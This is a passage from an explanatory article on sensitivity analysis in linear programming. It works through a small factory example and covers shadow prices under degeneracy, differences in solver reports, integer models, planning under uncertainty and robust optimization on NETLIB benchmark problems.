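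The approach works less well on larger problems. Wendell and Chen report that the maximum tolerance is often at or near zero for moderate or large problems, because they tend to have other bases that are optimal or almost optimal. Later work has dealt with this in two ways.

One is to give each coefficient its own upward and downward tolerance. In the factory, a rise in x or a fall in y can break only the condition with the 1/7 limit, and the opposite changes can break only the condition with the 1/5 limit. So x can rise by 14 percent or fall by 20 percent, and y can independently rise by 20 percent or fall by 14 percent. Hladík's procedure then enlarges any tolerance that still has room. In one of Hladík's examples, the symmetric tolerance is 20 percent. Giving each direction its own limit raises the tolerance for increases in one of the numbers to 50 percent, and the enlargement raises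 it to 140 percent.

The other way is to ask how much a change of plan would be worth. In *Tolerance Sensitivity and Optimality Bounds in Linear Programming* (2004), Wendell bounded the loss from keeping the original plan when errors exceed the maximum tolerance. Wendell and Chen plot this maximum regret as a curve. For the factory, it is zero for errors up to 14 percent. If both profits can be wrong by up to 20 percent, the most the factory can lose by keeping (20, 60) is $8, in a case where the best plan would earn $176. At 30 percent, the most it can lose is $22. A tolerance near zero is much less worrying if the regret curve rises slowly, since the competing plans then earn almost the same.

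### Errors in the constraint matrix

The numbers that multiply the decisions in the constraints, such as the two machine hours for each unit of x, form the constraint matrix. IBM's 1964 manual has a section on how sensitive profit is to these coefficients, but standard solver reports usually omit this analysis. Jensen and Bard calculate ranges only for products outside the plan, where changing a coefficient affects just that product's reduced cost. They call the coefficients of products in the plan "rather complicated to analyze".

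The rate at which the best profit changes is simple, however. If each unit of x needs δ more machine hours, the 20 units in the plan need 20δ more. To a first approximation, this has the same effect on profit as losing 20δ machine hours worth $1 each. In general, by the envelope theorem again, raising a matrix coefficient changes the optimal value at a rate of minus the constraint's shadow price times the level of the activity. *Mixed-Integer Program Sensitivity Analysis via Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Deza, Badilla and Dey, 2026) credits these derivatives to Mills and Freund. *The sensitivity of a linear program solution to changes in matrix coefficients* (Freund, 1984) treats the question at length. De Wolf and Smeers later extended Freund's result to programs with several optimal plans or several sets of prices, where an ordinary derivative may not exist.

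If a unit of x really needs 2.1 machine hours, the formula predicts a loss of $2. Solving 2.1x + y = 100 and x + y = 80 gives about 18.2 units of x and 61.8 of y, for a profit of about $178.18, so the prediction is close. But that profit requires a new plan. The old plan needs 2.1 × 20 + 60 = 102 machine hours, and the factory has only 100. If the manager discovers this late in the week and makes 58 units of y instead of 60, the profit is $176, a loss of $4, which is twice the prediction.

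The same absolute error in y's machine time matters more, because the plan makes three times as much of y. If a unit of y needs 1.1 machine hours instead of 1, the predicted loss is $6 and the actual loss after reoptimizing is $6.67, so the formula understates the loss here, although it overstated it for x. When the hours per unit change instead of the total hours, the best profit is a ratio, 160 + 20/(1 + δ) for x, and graphs of such ratios can curve upward or downward. Istace and colleagues describe the general result that the optimal value is a ratio of two polynomials on each interval where the basis stays the same.

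Ranges and tolerances for matrix coefficients also guarantee less than those for profits. Ravi and Wendell, in *The Tolerance Approach to Sensitivity Analysis of Matrix Coefficients in Linear Programming* (1989), let all the elements of one row or one column vary at once. For the factory's machine-hours row, the maximum tolerance is again 1/7. Within that tolerance, the factory should still make both products and use all its hours, but the quantities change. If both machine times are 1 percent higher than recorded, the old plan needs 101 machine-hours and the factory has only 100.

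Istace and colleagues found that decisions can also jump even when near-optimal plans are accepted. For example, the constraint tx ≤ 0 places no limit on x when t is zero, but forces x to zero when t is slightly positive. Deza and colleagues cite Robinson's theorem that optimal solutions are stable under small changes to all the data exactly when the set of optimal plans and the set of optimal prices are both bounded. The factory meets this condition because it has one optimal plan and one set of prices. The constraint tx ≤ 0 violates it at t = 0, where its price could be any non-negative number.

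Matrix errors often come in groups. Derval, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for changes of the constraint matrix in (MI)LP*, point out that a device's assumed efficiency may appear in a model once per time period, so one wrong assumption changes many coefficients together. If the factory's machines run 5 percent slower than recorded, both machine times rise by 5 percent. The old plan then needs 105 hours, and the best profit falls to about $175.24. For such errors, Derval and colleagues compute guaranteed bounds on the optimal value over a whole interval of changes.

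Deza and colleagues allow the objective, the right-hand sides and the matrix to change simultaneously. Their method uses the old shadow prices to calculate a new ceiling on profit, which requires an upper limit on each decision but no new optimization. Suppose the factory has 95 machine hours, a unit of x needs 2.1 of them, and x earns $3.20. At the old prices of $1, the available hours are worth 95 + 80 = $175. The inputs for a unit of x are worth $3.10, 10 cents less than it earns, and the factory can sell at most 40 units, so the ceiling rises by $4 to $179. The true optimum is about $176.36. Deza and colleagues prove that, if some plan has enough slack to absorb the matrix changes, the gap between the ceiling and the true optimum grows at most in proportion to the size of the changes.

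They extended the method to problems in which some decisions must be whole numbers and tested it on four types, including power station scheduling. When one number changed, the bounds were typically within a small fraction of a percent of the optimum and took less than a millisecond to compute on a graphics processor. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, took 2,000 to 240,000 times as long to reach bounds of the same quality, and 120 to 50,000 times as long when many coefficients changed at once by 1 to 10 percent each. This speed makes it practical to screen thousands of possible errors. But the bound applies to the best achievable value, so the analyst must still check whether the existing plan is feasible. In the factory example, the ceiling fell by only $1, from $180 to $179, but the old plan became impossible because it needs 102 machine hours and only 95 are available.

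## When do the reported prices and ranges mislead?

The price of a machine hour changes at 80 and at 120 hours, and the standard reports become unreliable when the recorded number of hours is exactly at one of these points. Suppose the factory has 120 machine hours. Its best plan is to make 40 units of each product, for a profit of $200, which uses every machine hour, every labour hour and all the demand for x. Two lines are enough to fix a corner on a two-dimensional graph, but three pass through this one. This is called degeneracy, which means that more constraints meet at the optimal corner than are needed to fix it. Degeneracy can result from ordinary planning, since a firm that buys just enough machine time to meet its demand ends up with exactly 120 hours.

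At 120 machine hours, losing an hour costs the factory $1, and gaining one adds nothing to profit. The dual problem has only one variable, u, for the price of a machine hour. The dual conditions are 2u + v + w = 3 and u + v = 2, so v = 2 − u and w = 1 − u, and every value of u from 0 to 1 gives an optimal set of prices. A simplex solver prints $0 or $1, depending on the basis at which it stops. An interior-point solver, which moves through the inside of the region instead of along its corners, can print a figure in between, such as 40 cents, which is not the rate at which profit changes in either direction.

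A manager who sees a price of $1 an hour might rent ten extra hours at 60 cents each and lose $6, while one who sees $0 might rent out ten hours at the same rate, collecting $6 but giving up $10 of profit. The printed zero can also hide a data error, as it did when a clerk entered 1,000 machine hours instead of 100.

### One price for buying and another for selling

Gal (1986), in *Shadow Prices and Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Programming under Degeneracy*, traces the discussion of two-sided prices to a 1969 note by Strum. In Strum's example, one more unit of a resource raises profit by 0.5, while one less lowers it by 1.4. Eilon and Flavell then argued that there could be more than two prices, since a third basis at the same corner gives another set. Gal rejects this because the third basis has a negative price and so is not optimal.

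The two correct prices are the resource's smallest and largest prices across all optimal dual solutions. Each dual solution gives a ceiling on profit, and at the optimum several ceilings coincide. An extra machine hour raises each ceiling by that solution's u, and a lost hour lowers it by the same amount. The lowest ceiling therefore rises by the smallest u, which is 0, when an hour is added and falls by the largest u, which is 1, when an hour is lost. Akgül, whose work Gal reviews, interpreted the smallest price as the most a firm should pay for an extra unit and the largest as the least it should accept for giving one up.

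Akgül also allowed for offers that combine several resources. At an ordinary corner the values of small changes add up, but at a degenerate corner a combination can be worth more than the sum of its parts. With 120 machine hours and 80 labour hours, an extra machine hour alone adds nothing and an extra labour hour alone adds $1. Both together add $2, because the factory can make another unit of y without giving up any x.

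### Two sets of ranges for the same plan

Two optimal bases describe the plan (40, 40). One contains x, y and unmet demand, and the other contains x, y and idle machine hours. In each basis, the third variable equals zero.

| Recorded number | Basis with unmet demand | Basis with idle machine hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine hours, 120 | $1, from 80 to 120 | $0, from 120 up |
| Labour hours, 80 | $1, from 80 to 120 | $2, from 40 to 80 |
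| Demand for x, 40 | $0, from 40 up | $1, from 0 to 40 |
| Profit on x, $3 | $2 to $4 | $2 and above |
| Profit on y, $2 | $1.50 to $3 | $0 to $3 |

Each price in the table is right for a change in one direction, but the left-hand profit ranges are too narrow. If x earned $5, the plan would still be 40 units of each product, even though the basis with unmet demand would no longer be optimal.

Gal proposes finding the range for a right-hand side by joining the ranges of all the optimal bases. For machine hours, the joined range is everything from 80 up, which is correct in the sense that at least one of the two bases is optimal at every point. But the price isn't constant over that range, so both prices should be reported with it.

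Gal shows that deleting a redundant constraint corrects the ranges for the profits but not those for the right-hand sides. At 120 hours the machine limit is redundant, since x ≤ 40 and x + y ≤ 80 add up to 2x + y ≤ 120. Without it, every extra labour hour would appear to be worth $2, but the true value is $1 because machine time runs short as soon as labour increases.

### Five packages and one transport problem

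Ranges can also differ between software packages when several plans tie for the best, even if only one set of prices is possible. Berkelaar, Roos and Terlaky (1996), in *The Optimal Set and Optimal Partition Approach to Linear and Quadratic Programming*, ran five commercial packages on a small problem taken from Jansen. Three suppliers hold 2, 6 and 5 units, three customers want 3 units each, and every route costs 1 per unit. Extra stock is worth nothing and an extra unit of demand costs 1, whichever routes the plan uses. The table gives the ranges for one supplier and one customer.

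| Package | Second supplier's stock, recorded as 6 | First customer's demand, recorded as 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CPLEX | 4 to 7 | 2 to 7 |
| LINDO | 2 and above | 2 to 4 |
| PC-PROG | 4 and above | 2 to 5 |
| XMP | 6 to 7 | 2 to 3 |
| OSL | 4 to 7 | 2 to 7 |
| Correct range | 2 and above | 0 to 7 |

None of the five packages printed the correct range for any of the three customers. XMP's output suggests that the first customer's demand is already at a critical point, although it could more than double before the cost per unit changed. All but one of the wrong ranges were too narrow. The exception was an OSL range with no limit in either direction, which Berkelaar and colleagues attribute to a bug. The other differences arose because the packages had stopped at different bases. An analyst looking for fragile numbers would have drawn up a different list from each package.

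### Three meanings of "unchanged"

The packages computed, as designed, how far the data can change before a basis stops being optimal. Koltai and Terlaky (2000), in *The difference between the managerial and mathematical interpretation of sensitivity analysis results*, point out that managers usually want to know something else, and warn that confusing the two can cause considerable financial losses. They distinguish three types of sensitivity. Ghaffari Hadigheh and Terlaky (2004) later gave these types descriptive names in *Sensitivity analysis in linear optimization*.

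| Type | What stays the same | Question it answers | Machine hours, recorded as 120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I, basis invariancy | The solver's basis | How long is this basis optimal? | 80 to 120, or 120 and above |
| II, support set invariancy | The set of positive activities | Can the same production lines keep running, with only their output changing? | Above 80, counting products only |
| III, optimal partition invariancy | The rate at which the optimal value changes | What is one more or one less unit worth, and up to what point? | 80 to 120 at $1; 120 and above at $0 |

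When the optimum is unique and not degenerate, the three types give the same range, except for whether it includes the endpoints. With 100 machine hours, for example, all three give 80 to 120.

Under the strict definition of support set invariancy, slacks also count as activities. At 120 hours all three slacks are zero, and any change in the hours makes one of them positive, so the strict range is the single value 120. A manager who only wants to keep both products in production can ignore the slacks, which gives the range in the table. Ghaffari Hadigheh and Terlaky also consider looser versions, including one for a manager willing to close production lines but not open new ones.

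In *Supporting Operations Management Decisions with LP Parametric Analyses Using AIMMS*, Dimény and Koltai (2020) consider the rate of change far more important to managers than the basis. Their example is a firm that plans six months of production at the lowest cost by hiring workers, dismissing them or holding stock. It starts with 300 workers and 500 units in stock, and must finish with 600 units. They lower the second month's demand from 640 units to 552 to make the solution degenerate. Under the best plan, the firm dismisses 34 workers in the first month and hires 472 in the fifth.

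For the first month's demand of 1,280 units, the solver printed a shadow price of −24.18 and a range from −2,152 to 1,280. Because the range stops at the recorded demand, the price applies only to a fall in demand, and each unit lost raises the total cost by 24.18. The cost rises because each worker makes a fixed amount, so the firm must either store the surplus or dismiss people whom it will have to replace in the fifth month. Someone who applied the price to a 12% rise in demand would expect to save about 3,700. In fact, a 12% rise saves nothing, and a larger one increases the total cost.

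### Extra linear programs and what they cost

The correct prices take two more linear programs for each right-hand side. The analyst adds to the dual problem the condition that its total equals the known optimum, and then finds the smallest and largest possible price. For machine hours:

- minimize u, then maximize u
- subject to 120u + 80v + 40w = 200
- 2u + v + w ≥ 3 and u + v ≥ 2
- u, v, w ≥ 0

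The answers are 0 and 1. Two further programs find the range over which each price holds. For the $1 price, they minimise and maximise the machine hours, M, while keeping the prices u = 1, v = 1 and w = 0 optimal. By complementary slackness, the plan must use all the machine and labour hours, so 2x + y = M and x + y = 80. Subtracting gives M = 80 + x, and since x can be anything from 0 to 40, the range is 80 to 120.

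The theory behind such calculations uses the optimal partition instead of the basis. The partition divides all variables, including slacks, into those that are positive in at least one optimal plan and those that have a positive reduced cost in at least one optimal dual solution. (The reduced cost of a slack is the price of its constraint.) Goldman and Tucker proved in 1956 that every variable belongs to exactly one of the two groups. The partition depends only on the data, so it is the same for every correct solver.

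| Machine hours | Positive in some optimal plan | Positive reduced cost in some dual solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between 80 and 120 | x, y, unmet demand | Idle machine hours, idle labour |
| Exactly 120 | x, y | Idle machine hours, idle labour, unmet demand |
| Above 120 | x, y, idle machine hours | Idle labour, unmet demand |

Interior-point methods find the partition as a by-product, because they converge to a solution in which every variable in the first group is positive. The alternating linear programs of Monteiro and Mehrotra (1996) don't need the partition, since any optimal solution of one program is enough to set up the next.

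At four extra programs for each number, a model with 10,000 right-hand sides would need about 40,000, whereas basis ranging needs only some arithmetic on a solution the solver already has. Dimény and Koltai reduce the time by starting each solve from an earlier solution and by skipping technical constraints that no manager would change. Jansen, de Jong and colleagues (1997), in *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming*, tried approaches based on bases, on the optimal partition and on optimal values in a large oil refinery model, and found them workable in practice.

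Dimény and Koltai trace the whole value curve for each number that matters. They compare three small problems whose usual reports are identical, with a right-hand side recorded as 14.5 that has a price of 1.04 and a range of 1.15 to 15. Just above 15, the price falls to 1.00 in one problem and to 0.43 in another, and the third has no feasible plan.

### What linear solvers print today

Basis ranging is still the normal output. More than 40 years after Strum's note, Koltai and Tatay (2011) wrote in *A practical approach to sensitivity analysis in linear programming under degeneracy* that most linear programming software gives misleading information when the solution is degenerate. The MATLAB function in MathWorks' *Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Programming* returns two limits and one rate of change for each number. JuMP's *Sensitivity analysis of a linear program* explains how to produce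 reports like Excel Solver's, which are mostly for introductory classes.

The manual for MOSEK, a commercial solver, warns that the solver's basis method takes little computation but "may produce misleading results", as the manual's own example shows. Three plants supply four stores, and the first plant can ship 400 units. For this capacity, MOSEK reports left and right shadow prices of 3, with a range that extends 300 units down and none up. Losing a unit of capacity does raise the cost by 3, but an extra unit would save only 1. The first plant would take over one unit of the third plant's deliveries at no change in cost, and the third plant could then ship a unit to the fourth store for 1, replacing one that costs 2 from the second plant.

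The problem often shows in the output, either as a range that begins or ends at the recorded figure or as a binding constraint with a price of zero. In MOSEK's example, the range stops at the recorded figure for five of the seven constraints. When either sign appears, solving again with the figure slightly higher and then slightly lower gives the price in each direction.

### When decisions come in whole units

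The methods so far assume that the factory can make any fraction of a unit. Suppose it makes both products in batches of ten. With 100 machine hours, the best plan is still 20 units of x and 60 of y, because both quantities are multiples of ten.

| Machine hours | Best profit, any quantities | Best profit, batches of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | $179 | $170 |
| 100 | $180 | $180 |
| 109 | $189 | $180 |
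| 110 | $190 | $190 |

When the factory can make only whole batches, losing one hour costs $10 instead of $1, because it must replace a batch of x with a batch of y. The first nine hours above 100 add nothing, and the tenth adds $10. The dual price is $1 per hour because it comes from the relaxed problem, which drops the whole-batch rule. That is the average value of the ten extra hours, but none of them is worth $1 on its own.

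Several arguments behind shadow prices fail when the factory must make whole batches. The value curve was concave because the factory could mix two plans, but an equal mix of two batch plans may include half a batch, so the curve need not be concave. Complementary slackness also fails. With 109 hours, the best plan leaves nine idle, which should make the price of an hour zero, yet one more hour adds $10. Strong duality fails too, since the lowest ceiling that hourly prices can place on earnings at 109 hours is $189, while the best batch plan earns $180.

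Changes in the profits per unit cause less trouble. The best profit is still the highest of several straight lines, now one for each batch plan, so it can't jump. But a solver can no longer calculate the range from one basis, because the plan that becomes optimal next may not be a corner of the relaxed problem.

Few solvers attempt a full sensitivity analysis. MOSEK offers sensitivity analysis only for continuous linear problems. The open-source solver lp_solve prints ranges for integer models too, but it calculates them as if the integer restrictions did not exist. Its manual page, *Sensitivity*, explains that including those restrictions would take too much computation.

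If a model mixes integer and continuous decisions, an analyst can fix the integer ones at their best values and analyse the remaining linear program. With the choice of warehouses fixed, for example, the prices for the delivery routes are ordinary shadow prices. They are valid only for that set of warehouses, so the analyst cannot use them to tell when a small change in demand would make it worth opening another.

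The more dependable method is to change a number and solve again. *Sensitivity analysis using LOOPS*, an example in the library of the modelling company GAMS, does this for a linear transport problem with two plants and three markets. It solves the model 12 times, raising and lowering the cost of each route by 30%, and saves the resulting shipments. The same loop works for integer models because it doesn't use dual prices, but each solve may take hours and the loop can miss a jump between tested values. Deza and colleagues' bounds for integer models are much faster to compute. They reuse the dual prices of the many linear programs a solver works through to reach its answer, but they do not identify the new plan.

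## Does a stable solution make a safe decision?

Ranges and shadow prices are a reliable guide only if the planner learns the true numbers while there is still time to change the plan. Many decisions have to be made before then. A firm puts up a building before it knows what its product will sell for, and a furniture maker buys lumber before customers have ordered anything. An optimal plan for such a decision can pass every test described so far and still be a poor choice.

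### Solving again and keeping the plan

Let V(d) be the highest profit achievable with data d, and let R(x, d) be the profit that plan x earns with those data. Shadow prices, ranges and parametric analysis all describe V or the plan that attains it, so they assume that the plan can be chosen again whenever d changes. A manager who has already committed to a plan x₀ earns R(x₀, d), which can never exceed V(d) and may be far below it.

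More cautious versions of sensitivity analysis can keep the same assumption. In *Robust Sensitivity Analysis of the Optimal Value of Linear Programming*, Xu and Burer (2015) let the objective coefficients and right-hand sides vary together within a set, and study the best and worst optimal values that can result. Even the worst of these is a value of V, which a planner achieves by seeing the worst data in the set and then optimizing.

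If the planner can assign probabilities to the possible data, and the average of R(x, d) is what matters, the plan chosen in advance should be the x that maximizes that average. This is a different optimization problem from finding V(d) for each d, and it can have a different solution.

### A plan that no known price would recommend

Stein Wallace argued in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty: Is Sensitivity Analysis of Any Use?* (2000) that a solution's stability has little to do with whether it is a good decision when the planner must act before the data are known. The customary advice was to trust a solution that stayed optimal over a wide range of data and, if the range was narrow, to use parametric analysis to find alternatives worth testing. But the best decision may not be among those alternatives.

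To illustrate, suppose a firm is planning capacity for a product whose price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The firm must decide whether to put up a building before it knows the price, but it can install the equipment either at once or later. The building costs 2. The equipment costs 2 if the firm installs it at once and 2.2 if it waits until it knows the price. If the price were known to be p, the firm would have three options:

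- Build nothing and earn 0.
- Build and equip at once, and earn p − 4.
- Build now and equip later, and earn p − 4.2, or lose 2 if it leaves the building empty.

At any known price, some other option earns more than building now and equipping later. Parametric analysis over prices from 0 to 9 therefore finds only two plans. The firm should build nothing if the price is below 4, and build and equip at once if it is above 4. Equipping at once earns 0.50 at the average price of 4.5 and also averages 0.50 over all prices, so it is the better of the two plans.

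Now suppose the firm builds and waits. It will install the equipment only if the price turns out to be above 2.2, which has a probability of 6.8/9, or about 76 percent. When that happens, the price exceeds 2.2 by 3.4 on average. The expected profit is:

(6.8/9) × 3.4 − 2 ≈ 0.57

Waiting beats the best plan that parametric analysis can find by about 14 percent. The firm pays an extra 0.2 for late equipment, which costs it 0.15 on average, but it saves 0.22 by avoiding equipment it would regret buying. The margin is thin, and if late equipment cost more than about 2.29, the firm should equip at once. However, varying the price in the original model would never have revealed the benefit of waiting, which comes from being able to respond to news. That model treats the price as known, so there is no news to respond to, and postponing a purchase only makes it more expensive.

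If the firm had to settle everything in advance, it could replace the uncertain price with the average price and still find the plan with the highest average profit. The profit of a fixed plan is linear in the price, so its average profit equals its profit at the average price. The same holds for the factory. If the profits on x and y fluctuate around $3 and $2, and the manager must fix the quantities beforehand, (20, 60) has the highest average profit however wide the fluctuations are. The problem in the capacity example arises because the price is uncertain and one decision can wait until the price is known.

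### Desks, tables and no chairs

Uncertain constraints cause problems even when no decision can be postponed. *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming*, which Wallace wrote with Julia Higle in 2003, adapts a textbook problem about a furniture company that makes desks, tables and chairs.

| | Desk | Table | Chair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lumber, at $2 a board foot | 8 | 6 | 1 |
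| Carpentry, at $5.20 an hour | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Finishing, at $4 an hour | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total cost | $42.40 | $27.80 | $10.60 |
| Selling price | $60 | $40 | $10 |
| Low demand (30% probability) | 50 | 20 | 200 |
| Middle demand (40%) | 150 | 110 | 225 |
| High demand (30%) | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Average demand | 150 | 125 | 300 |

A desk earns $17.60, a table earns $12.20 and a chair loses 60 cents. With demand set to its average, the linear program's optimal solution is to make 150 desks, 125 tables and no chairs, for a profit of $4,165.

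A sensitivity report on this solution would be very reassuring. Making every desk and table you can sell, and no chairs, is optimal at any level of demand, and the shadow price of demand stays at $17.60 for a desk and $12.20 for a table. The price of a chair has the tightest range, since it needs to rise by only 6 percent, to $10.60, before chairs become worth making. An analyst looking for a fragile number would pick that price, although raising it to $11 would add only $120 to the profit at average demand.

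Demand matters far more if the company must make its furniture before it knows how much it can sell. The plan for average demand costs $9,835. If demand is low, the company sells 50 desks and 20 tables for $3,800 and loses $6,035. The table compares this plan with two others, assuming unsold furniture is worth nothing.

| Plan | Low demand | Middle demand | High demand | Average profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
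| 150 desks, 125 tables | −$6,035 | $3,565 | $4,165 | $865 |
| 50 desks, 110 tables | −$1,378 | $2,222 | $2,222 | $1,142 |
| 50 desks, 20 tables | $1,124 | $1,124 | $1,124 | $1,124 |
| Best plan if demand is known first | $1,124 | $3,982 | $7,450 | $4,165 |

The plan for average demand earns its predicted profit only when demand is high, and on average it earns about a fifth of that. The best plan chosen before demand is known is 50 desks and 110 tables, although it is not the best plan for any one of the three demand levels. Higle and Wallace find it with a larger linear program that has one set of production decisions and a separate set of sales for each demand level.

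Its quantities depend on whether one more desk or table brings in more on average than it costs. A desk beyond the 50th sells only if demand is middle or high, so it brings in 70 percent of $60, or $42 on average. It costs $42.40, so the company loses 40 cents by making it. A table beyond the 20th brings in $28 on average and costs $27.80, so the company gains 20 cents. A table beyond the 110th sells only if demand is high, so it brings in an average of $12, which is less than it costs. The plan for average demand loses $40 on its extra 100 desks and $237 on its last 15 tables, which explains the $277 difference in average profit.

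These margins are so narrow that the better plan is also fragile. If a desk sold for $61, an extra one would bring in $42.70 on average, and the recommended number of desks would jump from 50 to 150. The average profit would barely change, but the loss in the low case would grow by about $4,200. Even when a model includes uncertainty, an analyst still needs to check which numbers the answer depends on.

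The plan with the best average profit may not be the safe one either. Making 50 desks and 20 tables earns $1,124 whatever happens, only $18 less than the best average. Higle and Wallace point out that maximizing expected profit ignores this kind of difference in risk. They compare an option that always earns nothing with one that loses $300 with a probability of 70 percent and gains $700 otherwise. Both average zero, but most people would clearly prefer one to the other.

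### Chairs as a fallback

The rule about chairs fails if the company buys its lumber and labour in advance but can decide what to make after it sees the demand. Its best purchase is 1,300 board feet of lumber, 325 hours of carpentry and 540 hours of finishing, for $6,450. That is exactly enough for 80 desks and 110 tables, which it makes if demand is middle or high. If demand is low, it makes 50 desks, 20 tables and 200 chairs.

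A chair loses 60 cents when the company has to pay for its inputs, but it brings in $10 once the inputs are paid for and have no better use. In the low case, the chairs add $2,000 of revenue and reduce the loss to $650, which raises the average profit to $1,730. Without chairs, the same purchase would average $1,130, less than making 50 desks and 110 tables, so buying this much is worthwhile only because the company can make chairs. Yet in the original model, no change in demand would bring chairs into the plan.

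### Why the predicted profit is too high

The predicted $4,165 is not the result of a mistake in the data, since 150 desks and 125 tables really are the average demands. It is too high because the model lets the company match its output to demand. In the notation above, four quantities always stand in the same order when the uncertain numbers are right-hand sides:

V(average demand) ≥ average of V(demand) ≥ average profit of the best fixed plan ≥ average profit of the plan for average demand

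For the furniture company, these are $4,165, $4,165, $1,142 and $865. The first inequality holds because the value curve is concave, and here the two sides are equal because V is linear in demand. The second holds because choosing after seeing the demand can't be worse than choosing before, and the third holds by the definition of "best". Knowing the demand in advance would be worth $3,023, the difference between the second and third figures.

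Looking at the worst case of V doesn't correct the prediction. The lowest optimal profit over the three demand levels is $1,124, so an analyst who solved the model again for each level would conclude that the company makes money even in a bad year. But if the company follows the plan for average demand, it loses $6,035 in that year.

### Tiny errors in 90 benchmark problems

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000) that errors much smaller than a two-thirds drop in demand can ruin a plan when they occur in the constraint matrix. They took 90 problems from NETLIB, a public collection of about 100 linear programs, mostly of real-world origin, that solver developers use as a standard benchmark.

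Nobody had recorded how accurate the numbers in these problems were, so the test described in the 2002 survey *Robust optimization* relied on guesses from how the numbers looked. It treated every coefficient in an equality constraint as exact, along with any coefficient in an inequality that was a fraction with a denominator of 100 or less. It treated the rest, such as 8.598819, as measurements or estimates unlikely to be right to the last digit. The test held the optimal plan for the recorded data fixed, changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01 percent, and checked whether the plan still satisfied the constraints.

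In 13 of the 90 problems, the plan violated at least one constraint by more than 50 percent of its right-hand side. Nemirovski (2012), in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, adds that the violation exceeded 100 percent in six of the 13 and reached 210,000 percent in the problem PILOT4.

### How PILOT4 turns 0.1 percent into 450 percent

PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) prints constraint 372 in full. It requires a weighted sum of variables to be at least 23.387, and the optimal plan meets that limit exactly. Only eight of the constraint's variables are nonzero in that plan.

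| Variable | Coefficient | Value in the plan | Contribution to the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₈₂₆ | −15.79081 | 255.6 | −4,036.3 |
| x₈₂₇ | −8.598819 | 6,240.5 | −53,660.8 |
| x₈₂₈ | −1.88789 | 3,624.6 | −6,842.9 |
| x₈₂₉ | −1.362417 | 18.2 | −24.8 |
| x₈₄₉ | −0.031883 | 174,397.0 | −5,560.3 |
| x₈₇₀ | −1.712592 | 14,250.0 | −24,404.4 |
| x₈₇₁ | −0.401597 | 25,910.0 | −10,405.4 |
| x₈₈₀ | 1 | 104,958.3 | 104,958.3 |

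The negative terms add up to about −104,935 and nearly cancel the positive term of about 104,958, leaving 23.4, the minimum the constraint allows. If the seven uncertain coefficients are all 0.1 percent larger in magnitude than assumed, the sum falls short of that minimum by 104.9, or roughly 450 percent of the right-hand side.

(The 2002 survey gives the size of these errors as 0.01 percent, but errors that small could produce a violation of only 45 percent. The 0.1 percent in the 2009 book agrees with the arithmetic. It also follows that the violation of 210,000 percent, which came from errors of 0.01 percent, must have occurred in some other constraint of PILOT4.)

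The seven errors are unlikely to all push the total in the same direction, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew 1,000 sets of independent random errors of up to 0.1 percent. The plan violated the constraint in half of the draws, as expected, because it has no margin and any net error in the wrong direction breaks it. In 18 percent of the draws, the violation was more than 150 percent of the right-hand side. Independent errors partly cancel, but their typical total is still about 35, more than the 23.4 the constraint requires.

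A violation can sound worse than it is when expressed as a percentage of the right-hand side. A shortfall of 105 is large compared with the right-hand side of 23.4 but small compared with the flows of about 105,000 that produce it. Increasing x₈₈₀ by 0.1 percent would eliminate the shortfall, if the other constraints allowed it. How serious the violation would be depends on what the constraint represents, such as a safety limit or an accounting balance, and on whether anyone can still adjust x₈₈₀ when the error is discovered.

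### A steady optimal value and a failing plan

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then looked for robust solutions, which satisfy every constraint for all data within an assumed margin of error. With a margin of 0.1 percent, the robust solution's objective value was less than 1 percent worse than the original optimum in all the NETLIB problems.

This is good news for someone choosing a plan, but it also means that sensitivity analysis of the optimal value can mislead. The robust plan is feasible for any data within the 0.1 percent margin, so the best plan for those data must be at least as good as the robust one. The optimal value therefore gets worse by less than 1 percent. An analyst who altered PILOT4's uncertain coefficients by up to 0.1 percent and solved it again, however many times, would never see the optimal value deteriorate by even 1 percent. The analyst could reasonably report that the errors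 hardly matter, while the plan actually in use missed one of its requirements by several times the required amount.

The shadow-price formula for matrix coefficients has the same limitation. When a resource's shadow price is low, the formula predicts a small loss, even if the old plan needs far more of the resource than is available.

The NETLIB problem greenbea has several optimal plans, which have the same objective value for the recorded data but differ in how much they violate the constraints when the data contain errors. In *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization*, Roos and den Hertog (2017) measured each plan's expected total constraint violation under the least favourable probability distribution of the errors. One optimal plan had about half the expected violation of the plan that the solver first returned.

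Robustness sometimes requires a larger loss in objective value. Roos and den Hertog report that with errors of 1 percent, 27 of the 90 original plans severely violated a constraint, and some robust plans had an objective value up to 10 percent worse. For a few problems, no robust plan existed. Their own tests suggest that much of this loss comes from requiring complete protection. They let the right-hand sides vary by 1 percent in 61 problems. In 47 of these, accepting an objective value 1 percent worse avoided over 90 percent of the expected violation.

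Errors in carrying out a plan do the same damage as errors in the matrix. If a device delivers 1.001 times the planned quantity, the effect on a constraint is the same as if the coefficient were 0.1 percent larger. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski illustrate this with an antenna made of 40 concentric rings, where a linear program sets the weight of each ring. The antenna should have a response close to 1 in a narrow band of directions and as little as possible elsewhere. In the optimal design, the unwanted response is at most 0.018. When they changed each weight at random by up to 0.1 percent, the unwanted response in 100 trials lay between 97 and 536, which would make the antenna useless. A robust design had an unwanted response of 0.065, more than three times the original optimum, but it stayed at that level under the same errors.

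### Where sensitivity analysis is the right tool

Higle and Wallace still see a use for sensitivity analysis, and consider it most appropriate when all the uncertainty will be resolved before anyone has to decide. Suppose the furniture company makes everything to order. It will know the demand before it buys any lumber, so it can always use the best plan for that demand. The stable rule about desks and tables is then the right rule to follow, $17.60 is the true value of another order for a desk, and $4,165 is an accurate forecast of average profit.

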